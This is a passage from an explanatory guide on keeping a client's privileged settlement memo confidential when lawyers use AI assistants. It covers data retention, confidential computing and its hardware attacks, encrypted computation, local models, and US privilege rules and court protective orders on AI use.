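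Fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights) and a method called selective synaptic dampening all failed this test. The only method that passed was training the model on random labels for the unwanted data. The researchers used simplified versions of each method, so the results don't show which would work best in a real product. Nachez writes in *Machine unlearning* that nobody has yet validated the test on large language models. A model that passes is only closer to the retrained one, so it may still contain traces of the data.

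Other work suggests that such traces usually remain. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that an attacker can distinguish an unlearned model from one retrained without the data. Ribero also cites a result that adjusting the current weights cannot perfectly reproduce retraining unless the method retraces every step of the original training. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) offers a test that can disprove a claim of unlearning, but passing it does not prove that a provider's model forgot the memo. Sarmasarkar tried the test on images and on text by Shakespeare.

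A model can retain a detectable trace of a secret even if no one can recover the secret from it. The best evidence on recovery is still Li and colleagues' attack on forgotten email addresses, which recovered hardly any of the random ones. But those models had forgotten the addresses through ordinary further training rather than an unlearning method, and a different attack might recover more.

The provider also has to find the memo in its training data before it can make the model unlearn it. OpenAI's terms allow it to separate a training copy from the user's account, and a provider that has done this may be unable to trace the copy. If a provider has already published a model's weights, unlearning changes only the provider's own copy, and the opponent can keep using the published one.

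## Keeping prompts from the provider

Deletion, filtering and unlearning all apply to a memo the provider already has. A provider that never holds a readable copy can't train on the memo, lose it to an intruder or hand it to a court.

Ordinary encryption does not keep prompts from the provider. OpenAI, like other large providers, encrypts data in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit ends at the provider's servers, and encryption at rest protects the stored log if someone steals a disk. But the provider normally controls the keys to the log, so its staff could decrypt it for a contractor or a court. Another company may even decrypt a prompt before the provider does. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's special addresses for the United States or Europe on OpenAI's behalf.

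The table compares five ways to reduce what the provider can read or keep.

| Method | Whom the customer must still trust | What the customer can verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The provider, both while it processes the memo and afterwards | Almost nothing from outside | Some features are unavailable |
| Customer-held keys | The provider, whenever the customer's key service lets it decrypt | When the provider asked to use the key | Running the key service |
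| Confidential computing | The chip makers, the software and whoever guards the building | Which software the server is running | Special hardware |
| Computing on encrypted data | The customer's own device and, in some designs, several companies not to collude | The mathematics and the published code | Minutes of waiting for a few words |
| A model on the customer's own machines | The customer's own staff and software | Whether anything leaves the network | Hardware, upkeep and usually a weaker model |

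### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a strong safeguard after the reply is sent, because the provider keeps no copy of the prompt that an intruder or reviewer could read or a court could subpoena. This is why the 2025 preservation order did not affect OpenAI's API customers with zero data retention. The safeguard does not stop an employee or intruder from reading the prompt while the server is processing it, and the customer has to trust the provider or an auditor that the deletion happened.

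The promise also allows OpenAI to keep the memo's KV cache, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed it. The cache doesn't contain the memo's words, but someone with both the cache and the model might be able to reconstruct them.

### Keys that the customer holds

Some business customers can hold the master key to their stored conversations. OpenAI encrypts a conversation with a data key it generates, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key with a master key that OpenAI never sees. To open the conversation later, OpenAI has to ask the key service to decrypt the data key.

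A customer that holds its own encryption key can make its stored conversations unreadable by withdrawing OpenAI's permission to use the key. Until then, OpenAI's systems can decrypt the conversations, and must do so whenever the model needs the text. Customer-held keys are most useful against someone who steals the stored data, or after the customer stops using the service. They are less useful in a lawsuit, because a court can order the customer to unlock the conversations, and a customer that destroys its key to avoid this may be destroying evidence.

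### How confidential computing works

In confidential computing, the model processes the memo inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes one such system in detail.

First, the software runs in a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, on an AMD processor. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key it doesn't share with the rest of the server, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.

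Next, as the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip measures the first programs to load by computing a hash of them. Those programs check the hash of the next layer of software, and so on up to the program that runs the model. If anyone changes a line of code in any layer, a hash changes.

The security processor then signs the measurement with a private key unique to that chip. The signed report is called an attestation. In simplified form, it is

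Sign(chip key; software measurement, hardware version, hash of session key, hash of nonce).

The session key is the public half of a key pair that the virtual machine has just created. Without this key in the report, a dishonest operator could show the phone a genuine report from a protected machine and then route the phone's message to an unprotected one. The nonce, a random number that the phone chooses for each connection, stops the operator from reusing an old report.

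Finally, the user's phone checks the report. It traces the signature back to an AMD root key built into WhatsApp. It also checks that the measured software appears in a log that Cloudflare keeps, and that Meta has not revoked it. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the message so that only that virtual machine can read it. Apple's devices similarly share a request's key only with servers whose measurements match a release in a public log.

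Meta also tries to prevent its employees from sending a particular person's messages to a compromised server. While the phone and server set up the connection, their traffic passes through another company, Fastly, which hides the user's IP address from Meta.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A match proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs. A phone can also confirm that the server has loaded the model Meta logged, but Meta keeps its models and the instructions it gives them private, so outsiders can't examine them. Users also have to trust Cloudflare to keep its log honestly, because the log is a simple list without the mathematical structure that would expose later tampering.

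Correctly measured software can also contain mistakes. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* describes a flaw that could let someone write files with full system privileges while one of Apple's servers was starting. Apple has fixed the flaw, but a phone that checked a server before then could have accepted an official build containing it.

Some information leaves the protected area by design. When a prompt requires current information, WhatsApp's assistant sends a search query in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits this to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, and does not attach the user's identity. A query containing the client's name and "$4,137,000 settlement" would fit within that limit, so a lawyer using such a system should turn web search off.

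### Systems in use

Apple, Google and Meta run confidential computing for consumer features, and OpenAI is testing it with businesses.

| System | What uses it | Hardware | Who has inspected it or can do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence features too demanding for the device | Apple's own chips; on Google Cloud, Intel and Nvidia chips with Google's Titan security chip | Anyone can examine the published programs; researchers can apply for access to live servers |
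| Google's Private AI Compute | Suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | An outside auditor reviewed the initial design |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat | AMD processors and Nvidia chips | Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but not the models |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | A small group of business customers | Isolated hardware with attestation | OpenAI promises independent verification, but the product is still in early testing |

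Apple launched its system in 2024 on its own chips and in its own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company began extending the system to Google's in 2026. Apple still controls the software there and keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, so a device should not accept a server that someone has added secretly. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. A user's phone cannot check how Apple prepares servers for the system, but auditors at Ernst & Young reported on Apple's controls over that process in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

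Google's system requires users to trust the company for more of its parts. Google's *Private AI Compute* emphasizes that everything runs on a single set of Google technology, and its promise of "no access" includes Google. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the ordinary processors use AMD's isolation, but the models run on Google's own AI chips. Google itself calls the protection on those chips "comparable to a typical TEE." TechInformed notes that an external auditor validated the initial design, which is useful but doesn't let customers check the software running today.

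Meta put more emphasis on outside review. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, examined the design, the attestation code, the graphics chip settings and the logs that leave the protected machines. PPC Land reports that WhatsApp has since used the same system for Incognito Chat, its feature for private conversations with Meta's assistant.

Unlike these three systems, OpenAI's Private Inference would let a law firm run its own document assistant. It keeps prompts and replies encrypted outside the isolated hardware. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, traces the plan to the company's developer conference in September. OpenAI had not published a price when the test began, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). A firm that can't join the test could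 rent confidential hardware from Google Cloud and run an openly published model on it, but would have to maintain the software itself.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on protected machines with Intel and AMD processors. They put a device built from less than $1,000 of parts between a server's memory and its motherboard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so the researchers could recognize repeated values and use them to work out secret keys.

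Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, which let them sign false reports that an unprotected machine was protected. The forged reports also let them make an AI program appear to run on protected Nvidia chips when it did not. They also extracted a private key from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD hardware. The attack requires physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

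An opposing lawyer is very unlikely to get physical access to the servers, but the provider's own staff may have it, and confidential computing is supposed to exclude them. Meta relies on encrypted memory to keep anyone with physical access from inspecting it, but TEE.fail shows that such encryption can fail. Meta also uses guards, monitors its servers and publishes a list of the individual processors it uses. The list should stop an attacker from extracting a key from a server bought elsewhere and passing that server off as Meta's. Apple's system on Google Cloud goes further by requiring, for its most sensitive parts, proof from hardware made by at least two independent companies. An attacker who could forge Intel's signature would still need to defeat the other check.

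The Nvidia graphics chips that Meta describes encrypt neither their main memory nor the links between chips. Meta considers both hard to tap because the memory sits inside the chip's package, the data moves very fast, and nobody sells suitable equipment for the links. The last reason is weak, since the TEE.fail researchers built their own equipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support encrypted links.

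An attacker can carry out a side-channel attack without opening the server. In one called Prime and Probe, a program running on the same processor fills a shared cache with its own data, waits for the protected program to run, and times how quickly it can read its data back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the protected program used, and sometimes what it was computing. The attacker needs to run software on the same machine, which the operator can always do. Meta notes that AMD treats these attacks as out of scope and leaves software developers to defend against them. Meta limits how often and how precisely operators can measure a protected machine's activity. Apple likewise says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks.

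*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that these systems lack the true guarantees of end-to-end encryption, because users must still trust the hardware maker and others. That is fair, but confidential computing still makes attacks harder. An attack that might otherwise take one curious administrator a few minutes requires rare skills and, in the case of TEE.fail, physical access to the right server.

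### What a court can still obtain

While fighting the demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them. A company with no readable copy and no key can give a court only scrambled text and whatever account records it keeps. A court might order the company to start collecting conversations, but in a system like Meta's this would require new software with a new measurement. Phones would refuse to connect unless the company entered that software in the log, where researchers could notice it.

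Meta's servers don't retain requests, so the phone has to keep the conversation and send it again with every new message. A legal opponent can demand the conversation from the phone's owner, subject to any claim of privilege. WhatsApp also lets users save a report of what its protected servers processed, including the messages and replies. The report helps someone check the system, but a lawyer who turns it on creates another copy of the memo.

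### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Providers want to detect people who use their models for cyberattacks or weapons, and a provider that can't read prompts can't do this in the usual way. This is why Anthropic requires 30 days' retention with its newest models.

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the system with Anthropic's policy. The customer stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls, and automated software looks for patterns across those conversations. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't receive the text.

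In September, Anthropic announced its own system, which keeps monitoring data in customers' cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can hold the encryption keys, and that automated software sends any warnings to customers without an Anthropic employee having to read anything. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud companies for storage and data transfer. Anthropic planned a phased release starting in fall 2026.

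Both systems protect the stored log better than ordinary retention does, but neither makes the text unreadable to the provider's software. They also give a law firm a log that it wouldn't have under ordinary zero retention, and an opponent can demand that log from the firm. According to its documentation, OpenAI may also store encrypted conversations itself for particular customers and models. It excludes these conversations from human review unless the law requires that review, an exception that matters to a client worried about court orders.

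A lawyer defending someone accused of hacking may have good reason to discuss the attack in detail, which could set off a false alarm. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant conversation, but the lawyer might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI privileged material. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems, along with software updates and incident response.

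### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets people use a provider's model without trusting the provider's hardware, because the server calculates with numbers it can't read. If E(x) is the encrypted form of x, the server can combine E(2) and E(3) to produce E(5) without learning any of the three numbers. The lawyer's device would encrypt the memo, the provider would run the whole model on the encrypted numbers, and only the lawyer's device could decrypt the reply.

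A second method, secure multiparty computation, splits each number into random pieces and gives them to different companies. To hide the number 4,137, a device could choose a random number r and send r to one server and 4,137 − r to another, with the subtraction wrapping around at a fixed limit. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the number. The servers calculate with their pieces and exchange messages, and the device adds the results. The method fails if enough of the companies combine their pieces.

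A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, and encryption makes each of them far slower. Steps that are not simple additions or multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, are especially hard to do on encrypted data. In 2023, a research system called PUMA, which splits the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a version of Llama with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 200-token summary of the memo would take almost 17 hours. Researchers have since found faster methods, but even with a tenfold improvement the lawyer would wait more than an hour and a half, and the leading models are much larger than this one. Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI have chosen isolated hardware for their private services instead.

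### Running the model locally

A firm can also download an openly published model and run it on its own computers, so the memo never goes to a provider at all. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is roughly

(billions of weights × bits per weight) / 8.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. One with 70 billion takes up about 35 gigabytes and needs a powerful workstation or server. Both need additional memory for the context. Storing each weight with fewer bits saves memory but can make the answers worse.

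A firm that runs its own model pays for the hardware and for someone to maintain it, and it can't download the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A smaller model may be good enough for shortening a memo, and the firm can test this on invented memos. For difficult legal research, the loss of quality could matter more than the gain in secrecy.

Local software can still send data out through web searches, error reports or connected tools. The firm can check this by running the assistant with the network disconnected, which a customer cannot do with a provider's server. The memo may also remain in the program's history on the laptop, where a thief, a colleague or an opponent searching the laptop could find it.

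## Deciding which protections amount to confidentiality

Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access and disclosure. Its official comment lists factors to weigh, such as how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without more safeguards, and how much those safeguards would cost. Even a model that runs on a firm's own laptop leaves a copy of the settlement memo that a thief could take, but a lawyer who has made reasonable efforts does not breach the duty if that happens.

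A settlement ceiling is highly sensitive, and replacing it with "[ceiling]" takes almost no effort. A lawyer who only wants a memo shortened would therefore struggle to justify typing the real figure into an assistant that trains on conversations.

### Opinion 512 and the client's consent

The American Bar Association (ABA) applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). It was especially concerned about "self-learning" tools, which train on what users type, because their later output could reveal a client's information. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* explains that a lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering such information into one of these tools. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, since the client has to understand the risk.

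The ABA's opinion is persuasive but not binding, and the ABA conceded that its conclusion might change as the technology does. States can also be stricter. California guidance that Katten quotes forbids lawyers from entering confidential information into an AI product without adequate protections, and requires them to anonymize what they enter.

Privilege can still be disputed when a client has agreed to let the lawyer use a consumer account. The client then has little basis to complain of a breach of duty, but an opponent could cite the agreement as proof that the disclosure was deliberate.

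### Where Rule 502 helps

Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits when a disclosure waives privilege or work product protection. Under Rule 502(b), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), an inadvertent disclosure is not a waiver if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. But this provision covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency.

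Suppose the client's lawyers give the plaintiff 50,000 documents in a federal lawsuit and include the memo by mistake. Rule 502(b) fits this case well. The rule's drafting committee noted that screening documents with advanced software may count as a reasonable step. The lawyers don't have to recheck everything afterwards, but they must follow up any obvious sign of a mistake.

Parties claiming privilege also have to prove their claim. In *US v. McDermott*, the court denied Arena's motion because Arena had failed to show that it had not waived the privilege. Law360's *'Lessons Learned'* reports that a Ninth Circuit judge doubted Uber's request to take back 42 documents it had produced by mistake, and told Uber's counsel that at some point "we have to say stop."

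Rule 502(b), by its terms, would not cover pasting the memo into an assistant, because the provider is not a federal agency and the lawyer is not disclosing the memo in a court proceeding. The lawyer also means to send the text, even if the lawyer has misunderstood the account's training settings. It would be easier to argue that the disclosure was accidental if the lawyer pasted the wrong document or an agent opened the wrong folder, but the rule still would not apply.

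The court would then apply the law that otherwise governs waiver. Before Rule 502(b) took effect, according to the committee, most courts found waiver only if the holder had been careless and slow to ask for the document back. A few courts never found waiver when the disclosure was accidental, and a few always did. Some states have since written their own rules. The one in Tennessee State Courts' *Rules of Evidence* sets the same conditions as Rule 502(b) but does not require a federal proceeding.

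Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a), which stops most waivers from spreading to other documents on the same subject, covers only disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. A client who waives privilege by using a chatbot therefore can't rely directly on the rule to protect earlier legal advice.

Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can order that a disclosure connected with the case before it does not waive privilege, and the order binds other federal and state courts. JD Supra's *Why Aren't You Using FRE 502(d)?* points out that such an order can cover deliberate as well as accidental disclosures and doesn't require proof of reasonable care. The other side doesn't have to agree to it. The Sedona Conference, a group that publishes guidance on litigation, advises against limiting these orders to inadvertent disclosures, but notes that they don't cover a party's affirmative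 use of its own documents.

A lawyer's use of an assistant to prepare a case might be "connected with the litigation," but the committee wanted the rule to reduce the cost of checking documents before handing them over, and a judge might confine it to that purpose. McGuireWoods already complains in *How Does a Rule 502(d) Order Work?* that some litigants and courts stretch the rule beyond its wording. A lawyer who wants the rule to cover an AI provider should ask for an order that expressly does so.

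A court order against waiver cannot create a privilege. Judge Rakoff held that Heppner's conversations with Claude were never privileged, so such an order would not have protected them.

### The terms of the *Morgan* order

In *Morgan v. V2X*, Judge Dominguez Braswell set conditions for putting the other side's confidential documents into an AI product. The conditions do not apply to a client's own memo, and she did not decide whether meeting them would preserve privilege. A lawyer can still use them as a checklist for a provider's contract, because they show what one judge considered adequate protection.

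| What the order requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model | It may still keep a readable log for other purposes |
| The provider may not disclose inputs to third parties unless the service depends on it | A court may order disclosure despite the contract |
| Any third party that receives inputs must accept duties as protective as the order | The customer may not know which companies these are |
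| The customer must be able to have all confidential information deleted on request | The provider may keep copies for safety or legal reasons |
| The party using the AI must keep written proof of these terms | The documents show what the provider promised, not what it did |

Both sides had proposed other wording. Morgan wanted to allow AI in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" if the provider's terms did not permit training or human review. Dominguez Braswell thought this dealt mainly with intruders and too little with what providers do with data. She found V2X's draft over-engineered because V2X seemed to have fitted it to its own contracts with AI companies. Unlike Morgan's, her version does not expressly forbid the provider's own employees from reading conversations, so a lawyer negotiating a contract should add a term that does.

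Deletion may be the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic's standard business terms let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years, so even Claude Enterprise might fail a strict deletion requirement.

In the Kansas dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, the protective order required anyone who planned to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete it all. Robinson reports that Tillman had at least a Business-level ChatGPT account. He could erase the files on his own computer but admitted he could not certify how the provider's retention and backup systems worked. Few customers could, so a lawyer should not sign such a certificate without written confirmation from the provider.

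### Stricter orders and who can afford them

Other courts have gone further than *Morgan*. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota barred the parties in July 2025 from putting confidential data into any generative AI platform. The order let Michael Fiorito, who had no lawyer, read the same data on a public library computer if he deleted it after each session, but he could not use even the most secure business assistant. The ban is easy to follow, but it does not match the risk of a leak very well.

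In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a case about emissions from a Kansas chemical plant, the original order required a party to give notice before using an AI tool on confidential information, so that the other side could object. It also required a secure environment and deletion of the information when the case ended, and allowed training only for a tool used exclusively in that lawsuit. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell extended the AI restrictions to everything the parties exchange, including documents that nobody had marked confidential. The parties may use "closed" tools but not "open" ones. Smith (2026) explains in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* that open tools train on what users upload, while the contracts for closed tools forbid such training.

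Mitchell accepted the companies' argument that nobody can practically take data back from an open tool. According to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026), the companies offered no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert, but the residents suing them never directly answered that argument.

The argument holds for a trained model but not for a log, which a provider can delete. Mitchell also feared that uploading documents would open them to "public consumption," but that phrase exaggerates how easily anyone can recover a document from a model's weights.

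Her other reasons depend less on how models memorize. Companies that expect their documents to end up in open tools may hand over fewer of them or black out more. Boehning and Toal (2026) add in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* that she relied on the facts of this case, which involved critical infrastructure and possible violations of privacy law. A lawyer in an ordinary contract dispute would find it harder to get the same order.

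Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, describes another approach from two criminal cases in Washington State. Those orders forbid loading protected material into an AI tool if anyone who has not agreed to follow the order keeps rights to the data. Bush doubts that many providers would agree to follow an order written for one case. Under a Connecticut order approved in April 2026, confidential material in AI tools should not be stored on public cloud servers, according to Mealey's *PFAS Protective Order Sets Protocol For Confidentiality, Use Of Generative AI* (2026). Depending on how the order defines public cloud servers, that could exclude many business products.

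The main objection to all these terms is that they favor whoever can pay for enterprise software. The residents in *Jeffries* raised this objection and lost, partly because they had not estimated the extra cost. Mitchell added that the restriction put the same financial burden on both sides. In practice the burden is unequal, because a company that already has the expensive software pays little to comply with a rule that requires it.

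Dominguez Braswell was more candid, acknowledging that her order would rule out most free and cheap AI products for confidential material and so put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She decided that the risk to confidentiality mattered more, but warned the parties not to mark too many documents confidential. Everyone could still use ordinary assistants for work that did not involve confidential documents.

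Running a model on the litigant's own computer could resolve much of the objection, since it costs little and sends nothing to a provider. But the wording of the *Morgan* order does not clearly allow this. The order permits AI only if a contract restricts the provider, and someone who downloads a free model may have no such contract. Although a local model would satisfy the order's purpose, a careful litigant would ask the judge before using one.

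### Which protection covers which route

The table compares seven protections for the memo. A contractual promise depends on the provider keeping its word. A tested safeguard has been checked by experiment or inspection, but not proven to always work. A provable bound is a mathematical limit that holds if its assumptions do.

| Protection | Stored log | Model weights | Shared server | Shared context | Court order to the provider |
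|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that forbids training | None | Contractual promise | None | None | None |
| Zero data retention | Contractual promise | Contractual promise | None | None | Contractual promise |
| Confidential computing | Tested safeguard | Tested safeguard | Tested safeguard, but weak against side channels | None | Tested safeguard |
| Separate cache for each customer | None | None | Tested safeguard against cache timing | None | None |
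| Permission checks before retrieval | None | None | None | Tested safeguard | None |
| Differentially private training | None | Provable bound | None | None | None |
| Model on the firm's own machine | Tested safeguard | Tested safeguard | Tested safeguard | None | Tested safeguard |

No protection in the table covers every route by which information can leak. Running the model locally comes closest, but a local assistant that searches the whole firm's files can still retrieve the memo for the wrong colleague. The only provable bound listed applies to training, and no major provider appears to offer it for a general assistant.

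A firm therefore has to combine protections. Zero data retention, a separate cache and permission checks together provide some protection in every column. The promise about the log is still the weakest part, because a customer can't check it from outside.

The last column concerns only orders to the provider. If a court orders the lawyer to hand over the memo, none of these protections helps, and the lawyer has to rely on privilege or work product. Replacing the ceiling with a placeholder protects the figure, but the rest of the memo still contains legal advice.

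### The memo in four set-ups

Suppose the client's lawyer pastes the whole memo into an assistant to shorten it. The table shows how well the law and the technology protect the memo in four setups.

| Set-up | Legal answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account with training on | Privilege is in serious doubt; work product protection probably survives | The provider has a readable copy and may train on it |
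| Business account with no training | Privilege probably survives, but the question is unsettled | The provider has a readable copy but has promised not to train on it |
| Zero retention with a separate cache | Privilege probably survives, with a somewhat better argument | The provider should keep no readable copy after the reply |
| Model on the firm's own machine | Privilege should survive, because no outsider receives the memo | Only the firm's own copies can leak |

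With the consumer account, a court that follows Rakoff's footnote may treat the memo as exposed without finding that anyone read it, even if it is still secret in practice. The lawyer may also have breached the duty of confidentiality by not getting the client's consent.

The business account has the opposite problem, because its contract helps the client in court far more than it protects the stored copy. The contract addresses most of Rakoff's concerns about confidentiality, and might satisfy *Morgan* if its deletion terms are good enough. But the provider's log contains the same words as a consumer log would, and an intruder who copied it would learn the ceiling just as easily.

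Moving from the business account to zero retention, by contrast, greatly reduces what an intruder could steal, but a judge who was already satisfied with the business contract would have little reason to treat the memo differently. The lawyer has to use only the features and models that the zero-retention promise covers. Because the provider keeps no record, the firm should save its own copy of any conversation it has a duty to preserve.

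The local model is the best choice on both counts for the client's own memo, but it may not be for an opponent's documents. Under the *Fiorito* order, a judge could decide that a program on a laptop is a "generative artificial intelligence platform," even though nothing leaves the laptop. The Kansas ruling against Tillman adds to that risk, because it treated giving an AI program access to local files as submitting them. The comparison isn't exact, since Tillman's program was connected to a ChatGPT account.

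If the client's chief executive uses the local model alone, her conversation may not be privileged either, because the model is not a lawyer. Keeping the conversation on her laptop protects its secrecy but does not make it privileged.

### After a suspected leak

If the firm discovers that a junior lawyer pasted the memo into a personal Claude account with training turned on, it should first preserve the evidence. It should export the conversation, record the account type, settings, date and terms then in force, and find out whether the lawyer shared a link or rated a reply. These facts will matter if the opponent argues waiver, and deleting the conversation before preserving it could look like destroying evidence.

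Everyone should stop using the conversation. The lawyer should turn training off and disable any share link. If an agent was involved, the firm should cut off the agent's access to the folder and check whether it copied the memo into a saved memory.

Once the firm has a safe copy and has confirmed that no duty to preserve evidence prevents deletion, it should delete the conversation. It should then ask the provider in writing to confirm the deletion and to say whether copies remain in backups, safety records or feedback records, and whether the provider selected the conversation for training. A firm with a consumer account may get only a standard reply, but the request helps show that the firm acted promptly.

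Deleting the log can't undo past training, because the provider stores the model's weights separately. But deleting it promptly can keep the memo out of later training runs. Barack Ferrazzano's *AI and Protective Orders* warns that once a model has absorbed information in training, nobody can effectively remove it, even by court order. A court might in theory order a provider to retrain or withdraw a model, but seems very unlikely to do so over a single memo.

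The firm should tell the client promptly, before the next settlement talks if possible. The opponent already knows the client's ceiling, but the client can still reconsider how much to offer and when.

The firm may also have to tell the court or the opponent, depending on whose information leaked. A leak of the client's own memo usually doesn't create that duty, but a protective order may require notice if the conversation included the opponent's documents. The *Fiorito* order requires a party who learns of a breach to notify whoever supplied the document, describe what happened and make reasonable efforts to fix it. In *Morgan*, the judge gave Morgan ten days to name any AI platform he had used with V2X's confidential information. V2X then had ten days to report whether it had dealt with any harm or wanted the court to act.

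Breaking such an order can lead to penalties. According to Robinson, the Kansas judge permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files where his AI tools could not reach them. The judge also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing its sanctions motion, but did not ban AI from the rest of the case or strike the filings Tillman had written with it. The Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (2026) warns lawyers that uploading protected documents may count as disclosure to a third party, even if they only want to work faster.

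If the memo reached the opponent by mistake during a federal lawsuit, the firm should assert privilege at once under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B). The opponent must then return, set aside or destroy the memo and try to retrieve any copies it has passed on, including one it gave to an AI provider. If the court has entered a Rule 502(d) order that covers the disclosure, the firm can rely on it. Otherwise, the firm can try to meet the conditions of Rule 502(b).

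Neither rule clearly helps with the junior lawyer's deliberate paste into Claude. The firm would have to argue that the client never authorized the disclosure, that the firm had trained its staff not to make it, and that it acted as soon as it found out. It should also claim work product protection, which is likely to survive.
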